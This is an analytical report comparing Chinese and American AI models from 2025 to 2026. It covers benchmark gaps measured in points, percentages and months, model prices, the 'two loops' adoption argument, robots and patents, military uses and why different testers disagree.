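On 27 October Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a new version of its Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests of work such as coding, scientific research and office tasks. For the first time, most of the index (60%) used private questions or answers. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points. The highest-scoring Chinese model that the firm highlighted, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46. Artificial Analysis classed K3.1 Pro as an open-weight model, although Moonshot had not yet released the weights. It reported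 that the gap between the best open-weight model and the leader was three points on the previous version of the index and 12 on the new one.

The 12-point gap is 21% when calculated the same way as Bloomberg's figure. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash was only 3% behind on LiveBench, but it scored 32 on the new index, leaving it 45% behind. It also finished below Claude Haiku 5.5, an American model that scored 36, well behind the leaders.

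The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, the highest of any model. The benchmark tests how well a model uses a computer's command line. On a related test of scientific research tasks, Kimi scored only 34%, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63%.

Arena's more specialised leaderboards were similarly mixed in mid-November. Alibaba's Qwen4 Max entered the front-end coding list in ninth place, the highest of any Chinese model. It was 73 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, so voters would prefer the American model's work about 60% of the time. Qwen4 Max came 18th on the agent leaderboard, where Arena credited it with a net improvement of 7.3%, compared with 27.4% for Fable 5.2.

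The newest Chinese result is from December, when MiniMax, which had attracted much less attention in Washington than DeepSeek or Moonshot, released a model called M4. IT之家's *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中* (2026) reports that M4 scored 47 on the Intelligence Index, level with Kimi K3.1 Pro. MiniMax's previous model, M3, had scored 19. M4 also scored 33% on a private coding benchmark, ahead of the newest models from Z.ai, Alibaba and Moonshot but behind Claude Opus 5.5, which had scored 46% in October.

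M4 was thus 11 points behind Opus 5.5's October score on the index. Anthropic had since released the stronger Fable 5.2, so the true gap in December was probably larger. Ryan Lee, who runs developer relations at MiniMax, promised only that the next version, M4.1, would come closer to Opus 5.5, not that it would beat it.

### Several companies near the front

The claim that China has nearly caught up does not depend on any one of these models. Between March and December 2026, six Chinese companies produced the country's best result on some prominent measure:

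- ByteDance led the Chinese models on Arena in March.
- Z.ai's GLM-5.2 became the first Chinese model in the global top three on a major benchmark in June, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Zhipu AI sparks new ‘DeepSeek moment’ with cost-effective coding model*.
- Moonshot's K3 followed in July.
- DeepSeek had the best Chinese score on LiveBench in September.
- Alibaba was the highest-placed Chinese company on Arena's front-end and agent leaderboards in November.
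- MiniMax drew level with Moonshot on the Intelligence Index in December.

The companies are close together, though they led on different tests rather than taking turns leading on the same one. In November, the best models from Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai were within six points of one another on Arena's general leaderboard, a difference about the size of the margins of error.

Lea made the same argument in July, writing that Kimi's arrival showed Z.ai's success "was not a one-off". *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, also stressed that DeepSeek was no longer China's only serious challenger. A broad group of strong companies makes China's position less likely to be a fluke, and it means that the failure of one lab, or American sanctions against it, would not set the country back very far.

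Even so, not all prominent Chinese experts claim that China has caught up. Zhang Yaqin, the founding dean of an AI institute at Tsinghua University, told China Daily that the country had been two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and that the gap had since narrowed to two to three months. Zhang's estimate is less than half of CAISI's spring estimate, but Zhang also described the gap as roughly one generation of models.

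## The case that adoption matters more than the best model

Officials who put China eight months behind and analysts who put it a few weeks behind are both comparing the two countries' best models. Others think a country's AI capability depends mainly on how widely its factories, offices, government and armed forces use AI. If they are right, a lead of a few months in models matters little, because the country behind can make up for it by putting its models into use sooner.

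Kyle Chan accepts that American models are ahead but doubts that this decides much. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, the Brookings version of the April testimony to the House committee, Chan (2026) describes China as running "several different AI races" at once: to make models more efficient, get people to use them and build AI into physical products. Chan concedes that the United States would have the decisive advantage if all that mattered were compute and the race to artificial general intelligence, or AGI (roughly, AI that matches people at every kind of mental work). Some Chinese companies talk about AGI too, but Chan thinks policymakers in Beijing mainly want a technology that improves manufacturing, health care, research and government services.

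The most detailed version of the argument comes from the staff of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), which the commission published in March, argues that China's open models and its factories each feed a cycle of improvement, and that each cycle strengthens the other.

### How the two loops work

The digital loop starts with open-weight models:

1. A Chinese lab publishes a model's weights, usually under a licence that lets anyone modify it.
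2. Developers around the world download the model because it is good and costs little to run.
3. Some of them train it further for a particular job and publish the result, known as a derivative.
4. Labs and start-ups build on one another's models instead of starting from nothing, so the next models improve faster and attract more developers.

For example, DeepSeek used its R1 model to improve one of Alibaba's Qwen models, and claimed the result could outperform OpenAI's o1-mini. ByteDance adapted another Qwen model to write captions for videos. In late 2025 it was the most downloaded model on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models.

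The physical loop starts in a factory, a warehouse or a robot:

1. A company adapts a small open model to a narrow task, such as spotting faults on a production line.
2. The cameras and sensors around the model record data that nobody could collect from the internet.
3. The company uses the data to improve the model.
4. The better model can take on harder work, which produces more useful data.

Luong gives the example of a factory in Guangdong that used AI and high-definition cameras to inspect products. Equipment repair rates fell by 20%, and the factory saved more than one million renminbi (about $140,000) a year.

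Small models connect the two loops. The digital loop supplies a growing number of them for use in the physical loop. Luong cites Nvidia researchers who argued that small models can do most of the routine subtasks in an AI agent's work at a tenth to a thirtieth of the cost of a frontier model. Small models also need much less compute, so Luong concludes that export controls, which are mostly meant to restrict the training of very large models, barely affect the physical loop.

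Both loops have weaknesses. The digital loop helps everyone who can download a model, including Americans. The United States has already had the same problem with its own open models. Luong reports that Meta was moving away from open models partly because Chinese labs had used its Llama models to catch up. An open model that a company runs on its own computers also sends no data back to the lab that made it, whereas OpenAI can see how people use ChatGPT. And the loop works only while Chinese labs keep publishing their weights. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* noted that the model's release in April went against a recent trend of Chinese labs moving away from open source.

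The data from the physical loop stay with the company that collects them, which makes them harder for foreigners to copy but also harder for other Chinese companies to use. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, complained in the People's Daily in April 2025 that China's high-quality data were "fragmented and scattered". Beijing has tried to fix this by setting up a National Data Administration and letting companies count data as an asset on their balance sheets. It is still unclear how much Chinese models gain from factory data. A saving of $140,000 a year is small for a factory, and pictures of faulty parts from one production line may not teach a model much about anything else.

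### Robots, patents and downloads

Several indicators recur in this debate. The robot figures below come from the International Federation of Robotics, as reported in Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) and the agency's Chinese-language report on the same count. The patent figures and the American share of publications come from Stanford, as cited in CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S* (2026). The other research figures come directly from Stanford HAI, and the figures on AI use come from Luong.

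| Indicator | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots installed, 2025 | 354,000 | about 38,500 |
| AI patents granted, 2024 | 97,990 | 15,920 |
| Share of the world's AI publications, 2024 | 17.8% | 7.3% |
| Share of the world's AI citations, 2024 | 20.6% | 12.6% |
| Notable AI models released, 2025 | 30 | 50 |
| AI adoption rate, second half of 2025 | 16.3% | 28.3% |
| Visits to the most popular chatbot, December 2025 | 451 million (DeepSeek) | 5.7 billion (ChatGPT) |

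China's lead is largest in robots, and it is growing. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025), China installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, or 54% of the world total. In 2025 its share rose to 59%, and it installed about nine times as many robots as the United States.

China also has far more factory workers. The Robot Report, a trade publication, says China has 166 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, fewer than the United States and far fewer than South Korea, which has 1,220. Robot counts are also weak evidence about AI, because a robot arm that repeats the same programmed weld all day needs no language model. They are better evidence that China has many places to use AI once it works well enough.

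Humanoid robots depend more directly on AI, and Chinese companies are building more of them than American companies are. Chan reports that Unitree made over 5,000 in 2025. According to CIW, Unitree's competitor AgiBot has made about 10,000 robots, while American companies are mostly still running pilots. The American humanoid Figure 02 spent 11 months on a BMW production line and loaded more than 90,000 parts. Chan thinks American companies still have the best self-driving systems and some of the best AI models for controlling robots, but may struggle to manufacture the machines on the same scale as Chinese companies.

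Patents and papers measure research rather than adoption, though people often treat them as signs of broad national strength. China received 74% of the AI patents granted in 2024, but over half of all citations in AI patents go to American ones, which suggests that inventors find those more useful. The gap is smaller for papers. The average American paper seems to have received about one and a half times as many citations as the average Chinese one, based on each country's share of citations divided by its share of publications.

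This comparison is rough because Stanford's data cover only English-language publications, 39% of which have no country listed. China also produced 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers in 2024, up from 33 in 2021.

Downloads are a more direct measure of adoption. Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face in August 2025, and seven of the ten most downloaded models that November and December were Chinese. By the end of the year, developers had published more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models. American companies also use Chinese models. Airbnb's customer service agent, for example, relies heavily on Qwen. Senator Cotton complained about this kind of dependence in July.

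But a download doesn't show that anyone used the model, and the figures on use favour the United States. The adoption rates in the table come from Microsoft, which had weaker data for China. The think tank RAND found that American models received 93% of visits to the leading American and Chinese chatbot sites in August 2025. Luong concedes that China's success with open models has not clearly won it market share in applications such as chatbots. The Cipher Brief cites as a warning that America ranks 24th in the world for AI adoption, with a rate of 28%. That rate is nearly the same as Microsoft's figure for America, so it probably comes from the same data, in which China's rate is much lower.

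These figures mostly describe people using chatbots. They could miss a factory that runs a Chinese model on its own computers, the kind of use the two-loops argument depends on. Businesses in China show some signs of catching up. CIW reports that China and Europe had the largest increases in companies' use of generative AI in 2025. Overall, the evidence shows that China leads in robots and in downloads of open models, but it doesn't show that China uses AI more than the United States does.

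Whether the United States or China ranks higher also depends on how much weight adoption gets. *Quantifying the AI Gap* (Li and Yin, 2025) combines seven categories into an index out of 100, on which the United States scored 68.1 and China 59.4. China led only in "social impact", which covers the use of AI in daily life and makes up 10% of the index. The two countries would tie if that category made up about 31% and the others shrank in proportion. Someone who thinks adoption matters most could therefore use the same scores to put China ahead.

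### How much cheaper Chinese models are

Low prices drive much of the adoption of Chinese models. In January 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored the same on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, according to Luong. Kimi cost $1.20 per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and GPT-5.2 cost $4.81.

CAISI found a smaller cost difference when it compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a cheap OpenAI model of similar ability. V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more. CAISI counted only tasks that both models solved, so attempts that failed quickly didn't make a model look cheaper.

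The range is wide because the two companies charge for different things:

| Price per million tokens | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| New text that the model reads | $1.74 | $0.75 |
| Text that it has already read and stored | $0.0145 | $0.075 |
| Text that it writes | $3.48 | $4.50 |

Reading 50,000 tokens of new text and writing 20,000 would cost about $0.16 with V4 and $0.13 with GPT-5.4 mini. An agent working on a long task rereads its earlier work many times. If it reads 200,000 new tokens, rereads ten million stored ones and writes 100,000, the task costs about $0.84 with V4 and $1.35 with GPT-5.4 mini. V4 is therefore cheaper for long tasks, provided it doesn't need many more tokens to finish them.

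The British government's testers reported much larger differences in July. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared each Chinese model with an older American one of similar hacking ability, on tasks that both always solved. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, while Z.ai's GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, while V4 cost $0.28, about a forty-fifth as much.

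The two institutes' results differ so much partly because they chose different American models. UK AISI compared V4 with a former flagship that still sold at a flagship's price, whereas CAISI looked for the American model that competed best on cost. Chinese models are therefore much cheaper than the large American models they match, but only somewhat cheaper than the best small American ones. A company that wants a cheap model doesn't have to buy a Chinese one, although it may still want open weights, for example to keep its data private.

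The price of a run can also be misleading. On UK AISI's simulated attack on a company network, a run of 100 million tokens cost roughly $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4. But V4 did not get as far into the network as Sonnet 4.5, an American model that was then seven months old and had not been at the frontier in hacking.

Some of the low prices come from better engineering. According to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), when V4 Pro handles a million tokens of text, it needs 27% as much computation for each new token as the company's previous model, and a tenth of the memory for storing what it has read. Subsidies also lower prices. Three Chinese regions have offered to cut cloud companies' electricity bills by up to half, and the government subsidises some customers' use of AI. Prices therefore don't show exactly how much less it costs to run a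 Chinese model. Customers benefit either way, but the savings that come from subsidies will last only as long as the subsidies do.

### Why armed forces may not notice a few months' lead

The adoption argument is especially common among people who study the military. The Cipher Brief calls a lead of three to six months "effectively meaningless from a military standpoint", because armed forces need years to turn new AI into an advantage in battle. A commercial model may be ready on release, but a military needs to connect it to old equipment, supply it with reliable data and decide who is responsible for its mistakes. Aaron Estes, the former defence official, said that most military AI projects get stuck between a working prototype and something troops can trust.

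In a war, a weaker model that runs inside a drone may be more useful than a stronger one in a distant data centre, because an enemy would try to cut the link to the data centre. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon gives the military access to its models only through the cloud, so it cannot build them into weapons or equipment in the field. In March the US Army announced a project to develop AI that works without reliable communications, but the project is still at an early stage.

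Less is public about China. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, found that DeepSeek had become part of the Chinese military's effort to modernise its health care. The Cipher Brief reports that Beijing is rapidly deploying autonomous drones and adding drone swarms to its military doctrine. In February, the Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu to its list of Chinese military companies. None of this shows how well the systems work or how many units have them, and the DeepSeek example does not involve combat.

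The Cipher Brief overstates the difference between the two countries when it argues that China could put its technology companies to work for the military "tomorrow", whereas America would first need a new law. Anthropic already had a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025, and it was the first company to run frontier models on classified American networks. The later obstacle was a dispute over terms. Anthropic insisted on restricting the military's use of its models for autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance in the United States, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Beijing can probably overrule a reluctant company more easily. But if armed forces take years to absorb AI, China's will too, because a government order doesn't produce clean data or trained officers.

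### How China judges its own position

Adoption is official policy in China. The main document is *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, which the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in August 2025. The initiative, usually called AI Plus, covers six fields: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The government wants smart devices and AI agents to reach a "penetration rate" of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030.

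These targets may be easier to meet than they sound. The document's examples of smart devices include AI-powered phones, internet-connected cars, home appliances and wearables. If a new phone with an AI assistant counts, China could meet much of its target as people replace their old phones, without making any factory more productive. The plans for industry are more specific. *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, translated by CSET at Georgetown University, includes a plan to select 1,000 companies as examples for others. The government also wants manufacturers to make deep use of three to five general-purpose models.

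The AI Plus document also shows fairly clearly what Beijing sees as China's strengths. It lists "abundant data resources, a complete industrial system, and extensive application scenarios", but does not mention having the best models. A later section calls for stronger basic theory, breakthroughs in AI chips and very large computing clusters, and a better supply of high-quality data. The State Council does not call these weaknesses, but its calls for improvement suggest that it sees them that way. Data appear on both lists because China seems to have plenty of data but too little that is ready for training models.

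Chinese executives have said more directly that the United States is ahead. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) describes a January 2026 conference in Beijing that brought together leading developers from Z.ai, Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent. Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at less than 20%, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. Executives at the conference also said that America's computing infrastructure was 10 to 100 times as large as China's.

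Tang Jie warned at the same event that the gap between Chinese and American models "may not have narrowed", according to Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*. Tang argued that China's success with open models could make it look closer to the frontier than it was, since the best American models are closed. Caixin's *AI Industry at a Turning Point as Chatbots Hit Their Limits* (2026) reports that several speakers thought chatbots were reaching their limits and urged companies to concentrate on agents that can do complex work.

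DeepSeek gave a more precise estimate in its technical report on V4. It found that V4 reasoned better than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro but slightly worse than GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and concluded that it trailed the frontier by "approximately 3 to 6 months". This estimate covers only reasoning. V4 was behind Gemini 3.1 Pro on tests of knowledge, and in DeepSeek's own tests of agents it approached the level of Opus 4.5, which was about five months old. CAISI, using a broader set of tests, put V4 eight months behind, and ChinaTalk's writers thought the gap felt larger than DeepSeek admitted. Three months is probably too low, since developers have reason to present their own models well.

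The executives' pessimism deserves some caution too, because they spoke six months before Kimi K3 narrowed the gap. Chinese companies may also benefit from seeming to be behind, which helps them ask Beijing for support and gives Washington less reason to tighten export controls. Still, the executives' view fits the government's strategy. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, said that China probably couldn't match what Google and OpenAI spend on training models, "but we are closer to the applications".

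Beijing also wants foreigners to use Chinese AI. Rogier Creemers, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told DW that China hopes its open models will create overseas markets for its technology. Adoption abroad could give China influence even if it doesn't have the best model, since developers who start with Qwen may go on to use Chinese tools, cloud services and technical standards.

### What cheaper models may not be able to do

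The main objection is that a few tasks, such as AI research, matter far more than the rest, and only the best models can do them. If a lab's best model helps it build the next one faster, the leader has its own feedback loop, and selling cheap models to factories won't help a follower keep up. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* argues along these lines that the gap may be widening as American companies use AI. On this view, V4's low price is weak evidence of who is winning.

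Cyber operations are another example. One previously unknown flaw in widely used software can give attackers access to thousands of networks, so the first country whose models can find it gains an advantage that many weaker models may not provide. UK AISI reported that in April 2026 two American models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. That same spring, GPT-5.5 solved 71% of CAISI's hacking challenges, while V4 solved about 32%.

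How far low prices can make up for lower ability depends on the task. Take V4's price of about a forty-fifth of Opus 4.5's, which would pay for 45 attempts instead of one. If a cheap model succeeds 5% of the time, and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 45 attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.95^45 ≈ 90%.

If the model succeeds only once in 1,000 attempts, its chance of at least one success in 45 attempts is 1 − 0.999^45, or about 4%. Making more attempts therefore works well for tasks that are hard for a model but not nearly impossible. It also requires a quick, low-risk way to recognise the right answer. A programmer can run a test to see whether code works, but a hacker's failed attempts may alert the defenders, and a scientist may need months to find out which of 45 ideas was any good.

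Small differences in reliability matter much more on long tasks. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a 50-step task without a mistake about 61% of the time. At 97% per step, that falls to about 22%. Agents can correct some of their mistakes, so the difference in practice should be smaller. But this is one reason a model that seems nearly as good as another in conversation can be much less useful as an agent.

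The supporters of adoption are probably right about most of the work that companies want to automate. On routine tasks that V4 nearly always completes, a company gains more by using the model it has in more places than by switching to a better one. The dispute is about how much of a country's power will come from ordinary work and how much from a small number of very difficult tasks.

Many Chinese researchers think AI can reach general intelligence by learning from the physical world, through robots and sensors, rather than mainly from ever-larger language models. If they are right, China's factories would be an advantage in frontier research as well, which would counter the claim that the leader's research loop will decide the race. Luong points out that American companies are betting heavily on larger language models, but so far the strongest models in both countries have come from training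 large models with a great deal of compute.

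## Why the measurements disagree

CAISI estimated in May that China's best model was eight months behind. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 3%. Converting one unit into the other makes the disagreement larger, so the difference between months and percentages doesn't explain it.

Bloomberg's figure comes from LiveBench, where Anthropic's best model scored 83.4 and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1. If those scores are treated as success rates, the American model's odds of success are about 1.17 times the Chinese model's. That ratio corresponds to about 30 points on CAISI's scale, where every 200 points triple the odds. American models were gaining 55 to 60 points a month on that scale, so Bloomberg's gap equals about two weeks of progress.

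The conversion is crude because averaging over easy and hard questions hides some of the difference between two models. DeepSeek also had five months to improve between V4 Pro, which CAISI tested, and V4.1 Flash. But V4.1 Flash trailed by 26 points on Artificial Analysis's index that same autumn, so DeepSeek had not caught up on everything, and most of the disagreement comes from differences between the tests.

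### The choice of tests

V4 Pro matched Opus 4.6 on the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, which put it two months behind the US frontier, but it was eight months behind on CAISI's benchmarks. DeepSeek's technical report put the lag at three to six months, longer than DeepSeek's own scores implied.

The table gives six of CAISI's nine results. The last column is the share of marks V4 lost divided by the share GPT-5.5 lost.

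| Test | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro | Marks lost, V4 against GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 96% | 91% | 90% | 2.5 times |
| FrontierScience (olympiad and research problems) | 79% | 72% | 74% | 1.2 times |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | 81% | 79% | 74% | 1.4 times |
| PortBench (rewriting tools in another language) | 78% | 60% | 44% | 2.5 times |
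| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set (abstract puzzles) | 79% | 63% | 46% | 2.6 times |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 71% | 46% | 32% | 2.3 times |

DeepSeek didn't need to misreport anything to get the more flattering result. On five of the nine tests, including all three in mathematics, V4 was ahead of Opus 4.6 or within a point of it. On the other four, it trailed by five to 17 points. A developer that mostly reports tests like the first five can show its model level with Opus 4.6.

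V4 lost about two and a half times as many marks as GPT-5.5 on each of three benchmarks, although the gap between their scores was six points on GPQA-Diamond, 33 on the ARC-AGI-2 set and 34 on PortBench.

CAISI describes only PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 set as held out and uncontaminated, and the ARC-AGI-2 set is only semi-private, so a few outside parties may have seen its puzzles. V4 did badly on both benchmarks, which suggests that its developers may have trained it for the public tests. The two software tests seem to support this. GPT-5.5 scored about the same on both, but V4 fell from 74% on the public SWE-Bench Verified to 44% on PortBench.

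However, OpenAI's small model, GPT-5.4 mini, fell just as far, from 73% to 41%, and Opus 4.6 fell by 19 points. So large drops on an unfamiliar test aren't limited to Chinese models, and may mainly show that a model is weaker than its public scores suggest. Distillation could produce the same pattern.

Testers can also change the gap by removing easy questions. In October, Artificial Analysis did this with a physics test called CritPt v2, dropping 30 of the original 70 questions because seven frontier models had solved them on all five attempts. On the remaining 40, GPT-6 Astra scored 72% and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 45%, a gap of 27 points. If both models could also solve the 30 easier questions, they would score about 84% and 69% on the full set, a gap of 15 points. The shorter test is better at telling the best models apart, but it shows a larger gap than someone who also asks easier questions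 would see.

Counting benchmark wins can also mislead. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) tallied Moonshot's published results and found that Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of 35 benchmarks and Claude Fable 5 on 12. That count puts K3 ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, but Moonshot itself conceded that K3 trailed both American models overall.

The lag in months also depends on the subject. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months across all subjects for open-weight models in early 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the gap for hacking alone at six to seven months, using Epoch's data on a later model, GLM-5.3.

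And some benchmarks are flawed. In October, Mantell and Stewart reported Epoch's latest reviews of eight benchmarks. Epoch verified one, judged three flawed, and had too little information to reach a verdict on the other four.

### Objections to CAISI's method

The Decoder warned that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda". CAISI's main answer is that it committed to its benchmarks in advance. That stops it from dropping tests on which V4 did well, but it could still choose, beforehand, the kinds of test on which Chinese models usually do badly.

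CAISI's findings have some support from the Chinese side. Yu Xiaohui, who used to run the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, described Chinese models as broadly comparable with foreign ones in basic capabilities. But he saw weaknesses in harder reasoning and tool use, according to China Daily. CAISI found much the same pattern in V4.

Private tests are harder to defend to sceptics because outsiders can't check the questions. If V4's nine tests were the only data, the two private ones would make up 30% of its rating. CAISI argues that secrecy keeps developers from training on the questions. The ARC-AGI-2 puzzles come from an outside group, the ARC Prize Foundation. CAISI wrote PortBench itself and promised in May to describe it more fully.

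A model can also score badly because the testers set it up badly. CAISI ran V4 with the settings DeepSeek recommends and reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond. That is good evidence that V4 was working properly on short questions, but weaker evidence that it was on the long software and hacking tasks, where it ran inside a general-purpose agent program that CAISI used for every model. CAISI also estimated V4's 32% score on the hacking challenges from a subset of them.

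The limits on how much text a model could read and write are another possible problem. CAISI allowed one million tokens, by its own weighted count, on PortBench and the hacking challenges, and half that on SWE-Bench Verified. It acknowledges that its SWE-Bench scores tend to be lower than other testers', probably in part because of these limits. The limits were the same for every model, which is fair in one sense, but V4's tokens are much cheaper than those of the large American models, so a customer with a fixed amount of money could let V4 work for longer.

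Results from Artificial Analysis suggest that the effort setting used in a test could change which model ranks higher. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 on the firm's index at the lowest effort setting and 58 at the highest, which cost ten times as much per task. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46, about halfway between the two.

In its price comparison, CAISI excluded American models that did significantly worse than V4 on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. These exclusions were bound to make V4's price advantage look small, but they don't affect the estimate of eight months.

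Together, the objections make the eight-month estimate less exact than it sounds, but they don't make the two-month estimate more plausible, because DeepSeek could choose which tests to publish after seeing the scores.

### Months, points and percentages

The choice of unit matters most when people compare gaps over time. A gap in months is the score gap divided by the leader's monthly gain. If a Chinese model trails by 300 points and the American frontier gains 40 points a month, the frontier was at the Chinese model's level 7.5 months ago. At 60 points a month, it was there five months ago.

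If the American pace rises from 40 to 60 points a month and China speeds up just as much, the gap stays at 300 points. The lag, however, shrinks by half a month every month until it reaches five months, five months later. It falls gradually because China is still covering ground that the United States covered at the slower pace. During that time, China is catching up when the gap is measured in months but not when it is measured in points.

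Before reasoning models, the frontier on Epoch AI's index rose by only six points a year, so an eight-point gap equalled 16 months of progress, compared with about seven months after they arrived. Progress may have sped up again since. According to *美国大模型为何再度领先？* by Qi Ruifeng (2026), a Chinese AI entrepreneur, the testing organisation METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. If other American labs sped up as much, a given score gap now equals only about half as many months.

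Progress also comes in jumps, so a small difference in scores can become a large difference in months. In Epoch AI's data, Z.ai's GLM-5.1 scored 149.9 in April 2026, almost the same as GPT-5 eight months earlier. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released the same month, scored 151.6. That is higher than GPT-5's score, so its American match is Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5 and was five months old. A difference of less than two points between the Chinese models, well within the margins of error, therefore cut the lag from eight months to five. This may partly explain why Epoch reported an average lag of four months in the same spring that CAISI reported eight.

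Percentages have a different problem, which is that scores on most tests can't go above 100%. Suppose the American model's odds of solving any question are always four times the Chinese model's, and that the questions are all equally difficult. As both models improve, the scores change like this:

| American model | Chinese model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 30 |
| 95% | 83% | 12 |
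| 99% | 96% | 3 |

The gap shrinks by nine-tenths, although neither model has gained on the other in odds. This effect might explain some of the fall in Bloomberg's percentage, but it can't explain why the two models were so close in October, because a top score of 83.4 leaves plenty of room for improvement.

### Whether the gap is growing

CAISI interprets its chart of American and Chinese progress as showing a steady lag, while The Decoder sees a widening gap. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) reprinted the chart under the title "Chinese Models Closing the Performance Gap".

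The trend depends heavily on the starting date. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), from the Washington think tank Special Competitive Studies Project, estimates the gap on Epoch's index by reading it off a chart. It puts the gap at about 26 points in September 2023, three in January 2025 and nine in November 2025. It also gives later scores of 163 for Claude Fable 5 and 158 for Kimi K3, a gap of five. The gap has therefore narrowed greatly since 2023, although it tripled between January and November 2025.

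Other measures disagree about 2026 as well. On the Artificial Analysis index, which The Decoder preferred to CAISI's chart, the gap had stayed roughly constant up to May. On LiveBench the gap kept narrowing, though a single release could account for much of the change. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* connects June's figure with Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which had topped the ranking for coding by agents.

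The Artificial Analysis gap then grew quickly. These are its results for the best American model and Kimi K3.1 Pro:

| Version of the index | Best American model | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version, before 27 October | – | – | 3 |
| New version, 27 October | 58 (Claude Opus 5.5) | 46 | 12 |
| New version, early December | 65 (Claude Fable 5.2) | 47 | 18 |

Nine of the 15 extra points came from the new tests, and the other six came from better models that American labs released in the following weeks. Qi gives the December scores and adds that GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon both scored 62. Kimi fell from fourth in the world on the old version to 12th on the new one. Qi thinks the new version is fairer because it gives more weight to difficult coding and science and to long tasks.

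Changing the tests makes an index more useful for comparing today's models, but scores from before and after the change can't be compared directly. Artificial Analysis therefore launched a separate Progress Index in October, which keeps one scale over time. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses it to count the days between the best closed model reaching a score and the release of the weights of an open model that matched it. DeepSeek R1 was 130 days behind, Kimi K3 was 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64.

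Raschka's measure showed China catching up during the same months that the Intelligence Index showed it falling back. On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 had 368 points on the Progress Index and Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap between Claude Fable 5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro can therefore be given as three months, 8% on the Progress Index or 28% on the Intelligence Index, all based on one company's data.

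In July, specialists' estimates of how far Kimi K3 was behind ranged from a few weeks to eight months. Counting the 95-day gap in Raschka's figures back from the release of K3's weights gives 23 April, the day OpenAI released GPT-5.5. K3 and GPT-5.5 also score about the same on Epoch's index, at 158. Two separate indexes thus put K3 level with GPT-5.5, which was just under three months old when Moonshot announced K3. A gap of just under three months therefore seems a better estimate than either extreme.

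The research firm SemiAnalysis argues in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) that looking for one continuous trend is a mistake. It divides the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agents. At the start of each era, a leading lab finds something new and jumps ahead, then the others work out what it did and close the gap. The firm found that open models matched the first closed model of each era in half the time they had taken in the era before.

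This finding is compatible with a widening gap, because by the time an open model matches the first closed model of an era, the leading labs may have released several better ones. The result also depends on where Cloutier and colleagues draw the line between eras and which tests they choose for each. They admit that they relied partly on personal taste, and that one of their benchmarks for the reasoning era, Humanity's Last Exam, has many known problems. Still, their account explains why the gap on Epoch's index has moved up and down instead of steadily closing.

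### Models that outsiders cannot test

All these measurements leave out models that are not publicly available. In July, Kimi K3 came third in Artificial Analysis's ranking, but only among models that anyone could buy or download. The ranking did not include Anthropic's Mythos, as the risk-analysis company RANE (2026) pointed out, because Anthropic had not released it to the public.

China also has unreleased models, which were the main reason for Carlos Perez's warning in The Cipher Brief. He noted that companies such as Alibaba and Tencent work under close government oversight, and that outsiders know little about what their private models can do.

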